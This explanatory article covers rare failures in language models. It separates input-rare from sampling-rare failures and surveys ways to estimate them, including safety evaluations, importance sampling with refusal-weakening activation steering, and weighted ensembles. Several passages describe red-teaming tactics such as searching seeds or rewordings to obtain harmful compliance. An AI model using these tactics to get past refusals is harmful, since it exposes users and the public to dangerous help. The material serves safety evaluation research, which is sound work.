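# Rare Prompts and Rare Samples: Two Sources of Rare Language Model Failures

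## How language models are sampled, trained and tested

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it generates a response one fragment at a time, usually choosing each fragment partly at random. Most responses from a modern chatbot are acceptable, but a few are failures, meaning they are unacceptable under some stated test. Examples include help with a crime, a false statement, or an unsafe action by a model that controls software. Failures can be rare either because the prompts that cause them are rare or because the model very rarely fails on ordinary prompts.

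Two imaginary models answer parents' questions about a child's dose of a common painkiller. The first gives a wrong dose whenever the parent states the child's weight in stones, an old British unit, and the right dose otherwise. The second handles weights in stones correctly, but about once in ten thousand tries it gives a wrong dose in reply to the plainest wording of the question. If a million parents a day ask each model, and a hundred of them write in stones, each model gives about a hundred wrong doses a day.

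The daily totals match, but the two failures differ in how easily a tester can find them. A tester who asks the second model the plain question a hundred times has about a 1% chance of seeing the error. A tester who tries stones on the first model sees the error immediately, but has to think of trying stones. The first model's failure is input-rare, meaning that it is likely on certain prompts, but users seldom send them. The second model's failure is sampling-rare, meaning that it is unlikely on any one try, but users send the prompt all the time.

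### Tokens, temperature and greedy decoding

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For whatever text it has so far, the model computes a score for every token in that vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

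P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of the response, or when the response reaches a length limit. Because each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, one unlikely draw near the start can send the rest of the response somewhere else entirely.

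Temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one token a probability of 90% and the only other token 10%, odds of nine to one. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to one, and the other token's probability falls to about 1.2%. At temperature 0.1 the odds are nine to the tenth power, and the other token appears about once in 3.5 billion draws. At temperature 2 its probability rises to 25%.

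At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the highest-scoring token at each step, which is called greedy decoding. This does not always produce the most likely full response. For example, the most likely first token might have a probability of 60% and its best continuation 50%, for a combined probability of 30%. Greedy decoding would still choose that response over one whose first token has a probability of 40% and whose continuation is certain, for a combined probability of 40%.

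### Why responses vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different responses to the same prompt in practice, though in theory it should always give the same one. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model from the Qwen family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of them 78 times. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text reached Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

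The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which a machine adds numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which the many parts of a graphics chip finish their work, often given as part of the explanation, does not affect a language model's output in ordinary use. A server given exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same outputs.

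The set of requests on the server changes. Servers process many users' prompts together in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order of the additions. A user cannot control how busy the server is, so from the user's side the result varies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the differences are in the last digits of the scores and matter only where the two top tokens are nearly tied. Once a difference changes which token is chosen, the two responses continue from different text and can become very different.

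Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling, while preventing numerical differences requires arithmetic that does not depend on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab implemented such arithmetic and got a thousand identical responses. The change slowed a test workload on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

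Other parts of the serving software also affect the output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the component that computes attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, and the text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. He also cites a survey in which the success rate of attacks on one fixed model varied by 8.9 percentage points across five serving programs, partly because of their default settings and partly because of numerical drift. A measured failure rate therefore applies to a model together with the software that runs it. However, most of the randomness in the rest of the subject comes from sampling above temperature zero.

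### Alignment training, refusals and jailbreaks

A model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. At that point it will continue a request for burglary tips about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then use alignment training to shift its probabilities toward the responses they want.

In the simplest method, supervised training, developers collect prompts with good example responses and adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make those responses more probable. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the weights to favour responses of the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often combine these methods, for example by training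 the grader on human comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's most capable models, describes using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer, which the company says also helps them follow its safety policies.

One result of this training is the refusal, a response in which the model declines a request. A model that refused everything would be useless, so developers also measure how often it refuses harmless requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around refusal training and obtain harmful help. In many of the experiments on rare failures, researchers send the harmful request in plain words, without a jailbreak, and count how often the model complies.

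Both kinds of rare failure can remain after alignment training. The probability formula gives every token a chance above zero, so the opening words of a harmful response remain possible even if training makes them a million times less likely. Some services discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which rules out some of these unlikely responses. Larsen (2025) adds in *The Instability of Safety* that the usual training methods optimise for human preferences and may not explicitly encourage a model to refuse the same request every time.

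Training also works directly only on the prompts that developers include in it, so developers test how far its effects carry over to other prompts. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data. The company reports high refusal rates, which are decent evidence that the training generalises to somewhat unfamiliar attacks, but weaker evidence about prompts that no attacker model has generated.

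### How safety evaluations work

In a typical safety evaluation, a model gives one response to each prompt on a list, and a judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. The lists are short compared with the number of prompts a deployed chatbot receives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Larsen merged two other public lists and had 876 prompts after removing duplicates. Company tests can be larger. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent.

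The judge is usually another language model given written instructions. Larsen's judges classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores harm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Moving that threshold would change every failure rate in their results, and judges also make mistakes.

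Most evaluations of this type take one response per prompt. In the system card for its Claude Opus 4.1 model, Anthropic describes its single-turn tests this way and reports that 98.76% of responses to rule-breaking requests were harmless. Its card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 still includes single-turn tests, along with tests of longer conversations.

A rate of 98.76% means about one failure in eighty responses. The same average could result if one prompt in eighty always failed and the others never did, or if every prompt failed one time in eighty. Sampling a second response to each prompt would begin to distinguish these cases.

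How much a single response misses depends on the temperature. Larsen sampled 20 responses to each of the 876 prompts from each of four small open-weight models, five at each of four temperatures. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the judge's label varied among the five responses on 5.1% of prompts at temperature zero and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of the variation at temperature zero came from the judge, not the model. A single response matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1, which is probably good enough for estimating an average.

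One response per request is not enough to find rare failures. Angell and colleagues took one greedy response to each of their 313 requests from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 1.6% of the responses were harmful. They then drew 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, with the wording unchanged, and found at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models they tried, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models, and the figures don't carry over to the strongest commercial systems. But a one-response test of any model will almost always miss a harmful response that occurs once in thousands of draws.

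Some tests allow repeated attempts. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the filters and other safeguards used in its products, so a failure in these tests would not necessarily reach a user. It also warns that error rates on its test conversations do not represent average traffic, because it chose conversations that earlier models handled badly.

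### The arithmetic of scale

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of perhaps thousands of examples with deployments that may handle billions of queries a day. If a chatbot receives n queries a day and each independently has a probability ε of producing a failure, the expected number of failures a day is nε, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number is one, and the probability of at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

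Angell and colleagues use the same example and treat the probability of at least one failure as roughly equal to nε, the expected number of failures, but that approximation works only when nε is well below one. This chatbot would have no failures on about 37% of days, exactly one on another 37%, and two or more on the remaining 26%. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure is above 99.9%. An evaluation that drew a thousand queries from the same traffic, with one response to each, would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

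A service that handles a million queries a day is small. ChatGPT receives about 3 billion messages a day, according to Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026), a September article on a Jordanian news site that relays a New York Post report. That figure may be out of date, because Samaa TV reported that OpenAI had already announced more than three billion in August 2025, when it expected to reach 700 million weekly users. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had passed one billion active users across its products, according to CTV News, so 3 billion is more likely too low than too high. At 3 billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 3,000 failures a day.

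The calculation uses only the overall failure rate, so it gives the same result for both painkiller models as long as queries arrive independently, which they don't always do. If someone posts an odd prompt online and thousands of people try it that afternoon, a model that always fails on it will fail thousands of times, perhaps after months without a failure. A sampling-rare failure on an everyday question has no such trigger, so it occurs at a fairly steady rate for as long as people keep asking.

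## Rare prompts and rare samples defined

The two painkiller models differ in how likely each prompt is to make them fail. The failure probability of a prompt x, written p(x), is the chance that one sampled response to x is a failure. In the first model, p(x) is 1 for a question that gives the child's weight in stones and 0 for any other question. In the second, p(x) is about 0.0001 for the plainest wording. Anthropic calls p(x) the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. The value of p(x) depends on the model, the sampling settings and the test for failure.

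The overall failure rate, r, is the average of p(x) over the query distribution, which records how often each prompt arrives. If q(x) is the share of queries that consist of prompt x, then

r = E[p(X)] = Σₓ q(x) p(x)

where X is a random prompt from the traffic and E stands for the average over such prompts. In these terms, an input-rare failure has a high p(x) on prompts with a small q(x), and a sampling-rare failure has a low p(x) on prompts that make up much of the traffic.

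In April 2026, Angell and colleagues described these as two axes of safety evaluation: the distribution of inputs that lead to harmful outputs, and the distribution of outputs that a model gives to any one input. They observe that most earlier work explored the inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied only the input axis. They ran very small models at temperature zero, so each prompt either produced the target output or didn't, and all the probability came from the choice of prompt. Their targets appeared on between one prompt in 100,000 and one in a billion. Angell and colleagues instead held a prompt fixed and estimated the probability over the model's responses to it.

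### Three models with the same failure rate

Suppose three models each fail on one query in 10,000 overall. In model A, one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do. In model B, every prompt fails once in 10,000 samples. In model C, 1% of prompts fail 1% of the time, and the rest never fail.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of queries that can fail | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
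| p(x) on those queries | 100% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Chance that a prompt which has just failed fails again | 100% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Between-prompt share of the variance | 100% | 0% | 0.99% |

A test that takes one response per prompt cannot distinguish these models, however many prompts it includes. If the test takes two responses per prompt, both responses fail on one prompt in 10,000 for model A, one in a million for model C, and one in 100 million for model B.

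The last row of the table comes from a standard result called the law of total variance. Let F be 1 when a response fails and 0 when it doesn't. Then

Var(F) = Var(p(X)) + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))]

The first term on the right measures how much the failure probability varies between prompts. The second is the average variance that remains once the prompt is fixed. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. The total on the left is r(1 − r), or 0.00009999, for all three models.

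In model A, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so the second term is zero and all the variance is between prompts. In model B, p(x) is the same for every prompt, so the first term is zero. For model C, the average of p(x)² is 0.01 × 0.01², or 0.000001. Subtracting r² leaves 0.00000099 for the between-prompt term, which is 0.99% of the total variance.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same split to benchmark scores, with the names data variance for the part between questions and prediction variance for the part within them. Taking more responses to each question averages away the prediction variance but leaves the data variance. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the formula for an average over n questions with T responses each:

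Variance of the estimate = (between-question variance) / n + (within-question variance) / (nT)

For a fixed total of nT responses, the estimate of the overall rate is most precise when each response answers a different question, but this design cannot distinguish models A, B and C.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the between-question share, usually called the intraclass correlation in statistics, for AI agents. They gave agents with web search the questions in GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use tasks, and ran each question 64 times. On the 26 hardest questions, an agent built on GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time and the share was 0.30, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. With GPT-5, the accuracy was 44.2% and the share was 0.63. Their formula overstates the between-question variance because chance also spreads out the questions'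 average scores, but only slightly with 64 runs per question. The results show that both kinds of variation can be large in practice, but because failures in these tests were common, they don't show how the variation would split for one-in-a-million failures.

### What the between-prompt share misses

A failure in model C requires a query from the weak 1% of prompts and then a bad sample, which those prompts produce one time in a hundred. The failure is therefore rare in both senses and fits neither definition neatly. But model C's between-prompt share is about 1%, which makes it look almost the same as model B.

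This is because the share measures how repeatable a failure is. If c is the chance that a prompt which has just failed will fail again on a second sample, the share equals (c − r) / (1 − r), which is very close to c when failures are rare. The share can never exceed the highest p(x) of any prompt. A low share therefore shows that most failures are hard to repeat, but not whether they could come from anywhere in the traffic or only from a small part of it. A developer who identified the weak 1% of prompts in model C could block them and prevent every failure, but model B has no such group of prompts to block.

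The between-prompt share can also be low when a model always fails on some prompt. A model D might fail every time on one prompt in a million, and about once in 10,100 samples on all the others. Its overall failure rate is again one in 10,000, and its between-prompt share is again about 1%. But an attacker who found that one prompt could make model D fail at will, whereas no prompt makes model C fail more than 1% of the time.

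One remedy is to report more of the distribution of p(x). Anthropic uses the fraction of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5%, that fraction is 0.01% for model A, zero for model B, 1% for model C and 0.0001% for model D, so a single well-chosen threshold distinguishes all four models.

A share of variance also doesn't show how much error there is in total. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) uses a related index, the fraction of a model's error that comes from scatter around its typical answer rather than from the typical answer being wrong. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) ran the released code for this index on invented answers to a three-option question. Eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1.000, the maximum, because all of the error was scatter, while one right answer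 and eight copies of the same wrong one scored 0.125. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors overall and still score higher on their index. Both this index and the between-prompt share should therefore be reported with the failure rate.

### The random seed as an input

A sceptic could object that sampling-rare failures don't exist. The seed determines every random draw, so if the arithmetic is also repeatable, the same prompt and seed always give the same response. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed with each request and gives repeatable output even above temperature zero. If we count the prompt and seed together as the input, every input either always fails or never fails. The between-input share is then 100% for models A, B and C, and every failure is an input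 failure.

The objection is mathematically sound, and the Gumbel-max trick illustrates it. The software takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds an independent random number from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, and picks the token with the highest total. These added numbers are the only source of randomness, and each token is picked exactly as often as its probability requires. If one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, their logarithms differ by about 2.2, so the less likely token is picked only when its random number exceeds the other's by more than that, which happens one time in ten.

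*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) rewrites a whole language model so that the sampling noise is an input, which lets researchers change the prompt while keeping the noise fixed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) regenerates the original random numbers and applies them to a changed input. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the technique to produce versions of a student's writing that would earn a different score. Treating the noise as an input is the natural choice for these purposes.

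The seed is a poor choice for describing rare failures, because which seeds lead to failures depends on how the sampling software is written. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) points out that data alone cannot distinguish the Gumbel mechanism from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. A different sampling program could therefore fail on a different set of seeds while giving every response the same probability and leaving p(x) unchanged.

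One practical exception is that some services let the user supply the seed. OpenAI has offered a seed field, along with a fingerprint that helps developers notice changes to the system, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). Someone who tried 10,000 seeds on one prompt to model B would have about a 63% chance of finding a failure. They could then repeat it by using the same prompt and seed, as long as the service kept the software and its arithmetic the same. A failure that was rare in sampling would then be one that a particular input reliably produces.

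### Hidden server conditions at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should make p(x) either 0 or 1 for every prompt, but the batch in which the server processes a prompt can still change the response. Verma sent one prompt to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and in a mixed batch of 128. Only the batch of 8 produced different text, starting at the 58th token. One prompt is too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result shows that a larger batch doesn't always cause a larger change.

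Most such changes do not affect the judge's label. Larsen compared five greedy responses to each harmful request and found that all five were identical, character for character, for 73.4% of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge's label varied on fewer than 10% of prompts for either model.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for changes in refusals. In three small models run at temperature zero, 0.51% of an automatic scorer's verdicts on safety prompts changed with serving conditions. A reviewer then read 63 candidate changes and accepted only 17 as real, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. In many of the others, the model had refused in different words. In a separate test of 55 apparent changes, 22 recurred on standard software and none on software whose arithmetic does not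 depend on the batch, which is good evidence that batching was the cause. The 0.16% estimate is less certain, because it rests on one reviewer and three models, and the rate before such review ranged from zero to 2.39% in Kadadekar's larger comparison of 15 models.

For prompts like these, p(x) at temperature zero is the share of server conditions under which the model fails. Those conditions are not independent draws with known odds, so a tester who sends a prompt a thousand times to a quiet machine may get identical responses and miss a failure that appears every evening, when the service is busy. An operator can remove this source of variation by installing arithmetic that does not depend on the batch, which moves p(x) back towards 0 or 1. It could move towards 1 if the response that is now fixed is a failure.

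### What counts as the prompt

A deployed model usually receives more text than the user's latest message. The software adds a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and any earlier turns of the conversation. Whether a failure looks input-rare can depend on whether the tester counts this text as part of the input.

Suppose a model always gives a wrong painkiller dose when the system prompt limits it to ten words, and one query in 10,000 comes through an app with that limit. A tester who defines the prompt as the user's message, and samples apps in proportion to their traffic, finds that every message fails once in 10,000 tries, as in model B. A tester who includes the system prompt in the definition finds that one prompt in 10,000 always fails, as in model A. Both measurements are correct, but only the second tester learns what to fix. Larsen's tests used no system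 prompt, so the same models could give different results inside a product.

Earlier turns also contain the model's own responses, so a rare draw early in a conversation can become part of a later prompt.

Wording raises a similar problem, because people can make the same request with different prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the target models, and found that rewording could change p(x) by several orders of magnitude. For one request about promoting hostility to foreigners, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the worst of the 25 rewordings. Even 10,000 responses would be too few to confirm the smaller estimate directly, but direct sampling produced harmful responses sooner from the rewordings estimated to be most dangerous. Testers would count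 these differences as variation within a request if they fix the request and vary the wording, but as variation between prompts if they fix the exact text.

Graham and colleagues found a much smaller effect from framing. They asked models 20 short questions, nearly all factual, in a neutral form and in two other forms that added something irrelevant, such as a tip or a threat. They took 20 responses to each version and had a judge sort them into incompatible positions. Where a model's responses disagreed noticeably, the disagreement among responses to the same version was several times the extra disagreement from changing the version. This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' findings, because 20 responses are far too few to detect a failure probability rising from one in a million to one in a thousand, and a question about whether goldfish have short memories is unlikely to be near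 the boundary between refusing and complying.

### Rare among which users

How rare a prompt is depends on who sends the prompts. Questions that give a child's weight in stones may be one in 10,000 worldwide but common in Britain. If the first painkiller model became popular with British parents, its failure rate would rise steeply without any change to the model. In the formula for r, the weights q(x) would change while every p(x) stayed the same.

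Attackers deliberately change how often each prompt appears. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to care about failures too rare to appear in training, since an adversary can make the inputs that cause them much more common. Suppose attackers send 1% of all queries and know each model's worst prompts. They succeed every time against model A, which raises the overall failure rate from 0.01% to about 1%. They succeed on 1% of their queries against model C, which roughly doubles the overall rate to 0.02%. Choosing prompts doesn't help them against model B, though they can still send the same prompt repeatedly.

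The between-prompt share also depends on the population. If attackers send only model C's weak prompts, every prompt has the same p(x) of 1%, so the share falls to zero. For this population the failure is purely sampling-rare, even though the attackers use the same model as ordinary users.

### What is held fixed and what is redrawn

The distinction between the two kinds of rarity still holds in these cases, but it depends on what the tester holds fixed and what they redraw. Testers who call a failure sampling-rare should state what stays the same between samples, such as the exact text, the system prompt and the temperature, and what varies, such as the seed and the server load. If they call it input-rare, they should name the population whose prompts they are describing. Without these details, two careful testers can classify the same failure differently and both be right.

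The choice has practical consequences because different people control each part. Users choose their words and how many times to ask. The company that builds an app writes the system prompt. The model's provider controls the serving software and, increasingly, the sampling settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, this Anthropic model ignores any temperature developers send, along with two other settings that limit which tokens the software can draw. A user of such a model cannot make its responses more or less random, but can still ask for another response to the same prompt.

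## Measuring how often one prompt fails

The direct way to measure p(x) is to send the same prompt n times with the same settings, count the failures, k, and estimate the rate as k/n. When failures are rare, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, which is about 10% with 100 failures and about 30% with ten. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that for a failure rate of one in 100,000, reducing the standard error to a tenth of that rate takes about ten million responses.

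A tester who sees no failures at all can still put an upper limit on p(x). If the true probability is p, the chance that all n responses pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any prompt with a higher p(x) would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The limit is 3% after 100 clean responses and 0.03% after 10,000. A prompt at the second limit would still fail about 300 times a day if a million people a day sent it. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean responses.

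Angell and colleagues sampled five models 10,000 times on each of their 313 requests. The table gives the share of requests that obtained a harmful response from each model.

| Model | One greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

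The last column counts requests that produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 draws, so the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B is not the rate at which it complies with harmful requests. For Olmo, 257 of the 313 requests produced no harmful response, and the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on p(x) for each of them at 0.03%. Some of the 257 could still be above that limit. If all 313 requests had a p(x) of exactly 0.03%, about 16 would still have produced no harmful response in 10,000 draws.

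The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few responses per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen did, but by 1,000 responses the order had reversed. This can happen when one model complies fairly often with a few harmful requests and the other complies rarely with many. Suppose the first model complies 10% of the time on 5% of requests and never on the rest, while the second complies once in a thousand tries on 60% of requests and never on the rest. With one response per request, the expected failure rate is 0.5% for the first model and 0.06% for the second. With 10,000 responses per request, the share of requests that get at least one harmful response is about 5% for the first and 60% for the second.

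### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues' main contribution is a cheaper way to estimate p(x), using importance sampling. The tester draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, which fails much more often than the original. Each failure then counts for less, in proportion to how much more likely the proposal was to produce it. The estimate is

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)

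where yᵢ is the i-th response from the proposal and h(yᵢ) is 1 if the judge calls it a failure and 0 otherwise. P(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the original model gives exactly that response, and Q(yᵢ | x) is the same probability for the proposal.

Suppose the original model complies with a request once in 10,000 tries, and the proposal complies half the time. Each harmful response from the proposal then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 responses are harmful, they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. By chance the count might be 239 or 261, but that would change the estimate by about 4%. Direct sampling would need about five million responses to be as precise.

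Angell and colleagues built the proposal using activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. They compared the model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then weakened its activity along that direction. The steered model refuses less often but otherwise writes much like the original.

A heavily steered model makes a poor proposal because its responses can differ too much from the original's. The correction factor for a response is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the proposal is 5% less likely than the original to choose each of 200 tokens, the factor exceeds 28,000, so a single response can outweigh all the others. To limit this problem, Angell and colleagues blended the two models' probabilities at each token, which also ensures that the proposal can produce every response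 the original can. They also had the steered model write only the opening tokens and the original finish the response, so that only the opening contributes to the correction.

They tried different steering strengths, blends and switching points on 10% of the requests, chose the combination that best matched the original model's harmful responses, and used that one proposal for every request. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. They also tested it on innocent questions, using 20 leading questions that invited flattery and 20 that invited invented facts. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where failures were rarest.

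A saving of 10 to 20 times is far below the 10,000 times in the invented example, because a real model can fail in several ways and the proposal may make only some of them more likely. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 0.00005. The first begins with an agreement, and the second begins with a refusal that the model then abandons. The proposal produces the first kind half the time and the second kind once in 100,000 tries. A run of 500 responses will nearly always contain only the first kind and give an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true value of 0.0001. About one run in 200 will also contain a failure of the second kind, whose correction factor of 5 will make the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is exactly right, but a tester who does one run will probably get a figure that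 is too low.

The method's smallest estimates are therefore the least trustworthy. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated a p(x) of five in a trillion for Phi-4. Checking that figure by direct sampling would take an impractical number of samples, and their accuracy tests excluded requests that had produced no harmful response in 10,000 direct draws. The estimate is decent evidence that the failure is very rare for that wording, but the true probability could easily be many times higher.

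The method also requires the model's weights, both to steer the model and to calculate P(yᵢ | x). Outside researchers can use it on open-weight models, but only the developer can use it on a commercial model whose weights are private. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only token probabilities and the ability to supply the start of a response. They tested the method on single responses from models that don't reason before answering, and they give formulas for extending it to reasoning models and conversations.

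### How rewording changes the estimate

An estimate of p(x) applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues tried 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, and the estimate often changed enormously. On the gender request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimate from five in a trillion to 0.15%. Qwen's estimate was exactly zero for the original wording, because none of the sampled responses was harmful, and 14% for the worst rewording.

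The largest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, because it was selected partly by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore checked their worst rewordings by directly sampling 100 responses to each version of 100 requests. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful response rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. The effect is clearly real, but some of it comes from changes in meaning. Grok-3, which wrote the rewordings, mostly kept the meaning of each request. In one about disputing a card charge, however, it dropped the user's remark that this was the only way to "trick" the shop into a refund, which made the request sound more innocent.

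This makes the failure rate of a single wording a poor estimate of the failure rate of the whole request. Suppose a request has 25 equally common wordings, of which 24 have a p(x) of one in a million and one has a p(x) of 10%. The average over wordings is 0.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the one wording that often fails. A tester who picks a wording at random has a 96% chance of picking one whose p(x) is about 4,000 times lower than that average. Drawing more responses to that wording would measure its p(x) more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 0.4%.

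Estimates for many prompts are more useful, because they show how p(x) is distributed. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose p(x) is at most some threshold τ. If a deployment receives n independent queries from the same source, the chance that at least one has a p(x) above the threshold is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the tested queries have a p(x) above the threshold, the next 100 queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query, and the next 500 have a 99% chance. Angell and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by using a random 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest p(x) among queries drawn from the remaining 70%. The predictions were close.

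That is easier than predicting failures in a real deployment, because both parts contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. The test covered new wordings but no new kinds of request. The formula also cannot predict queries with a higher p(x) than the highest in the sample. If no tested query has a p(x) above 50%, F(0.5) is 1 and the predicted chance of encountering such a query is zero, however many queries arrive.

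### Markov chains and weighted ensembles

Two other methods come from physics, where researchers have long studied rare events such as a molecule changing shape. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They used a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before. They started with a complete response, cut it at some point and had the model write a new ending. A rule that favours rarer responses then accepted or rejected the change. Repeating this process gradually led the chain to responses that direct sampling hardly ever produces. They ran chains with different strengths of preference and combined the results to recover the original model's probabilities. They tested the method on a very small model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read or had unusually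 high or low probability. The paper shows how to do the calculation, but doesn't test it on safety failures.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) started many responses at once and paused them every few tokens. At each pause they grouped the partial responses by how they seemed to be developing, copied some from the groups that seemed closer to failure and dropped some from the crowded groups. Each partial response carries a share of the total probability, and the method adjusts these shares so that copying and dropping responses doesn't change any group's total. For example, if ten of 1,000 partial responses seem close to failure and together carry 1% of the probability, the method might replace them with 500 copies carrying 0.002% each. The estimated probability of failure is the sum of the shares carried by the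 responses that fail.

Weighted ensemble takes all its text from the original model, so testers don't need to build a proposal. This helps when they later change their definition of a failure. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the responses they already had. The weighted-ensemble estimates were mostly within a few percent of the new rate. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method, whose proposal was built for the old definition, was 58% too low.

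The grouping has to be informative. For a toxic-story event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version grouped early text by the model's internal activity and later text by the toxicity score. It was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was even worse. The best version needs access to the model's internals, as importance sampling does.

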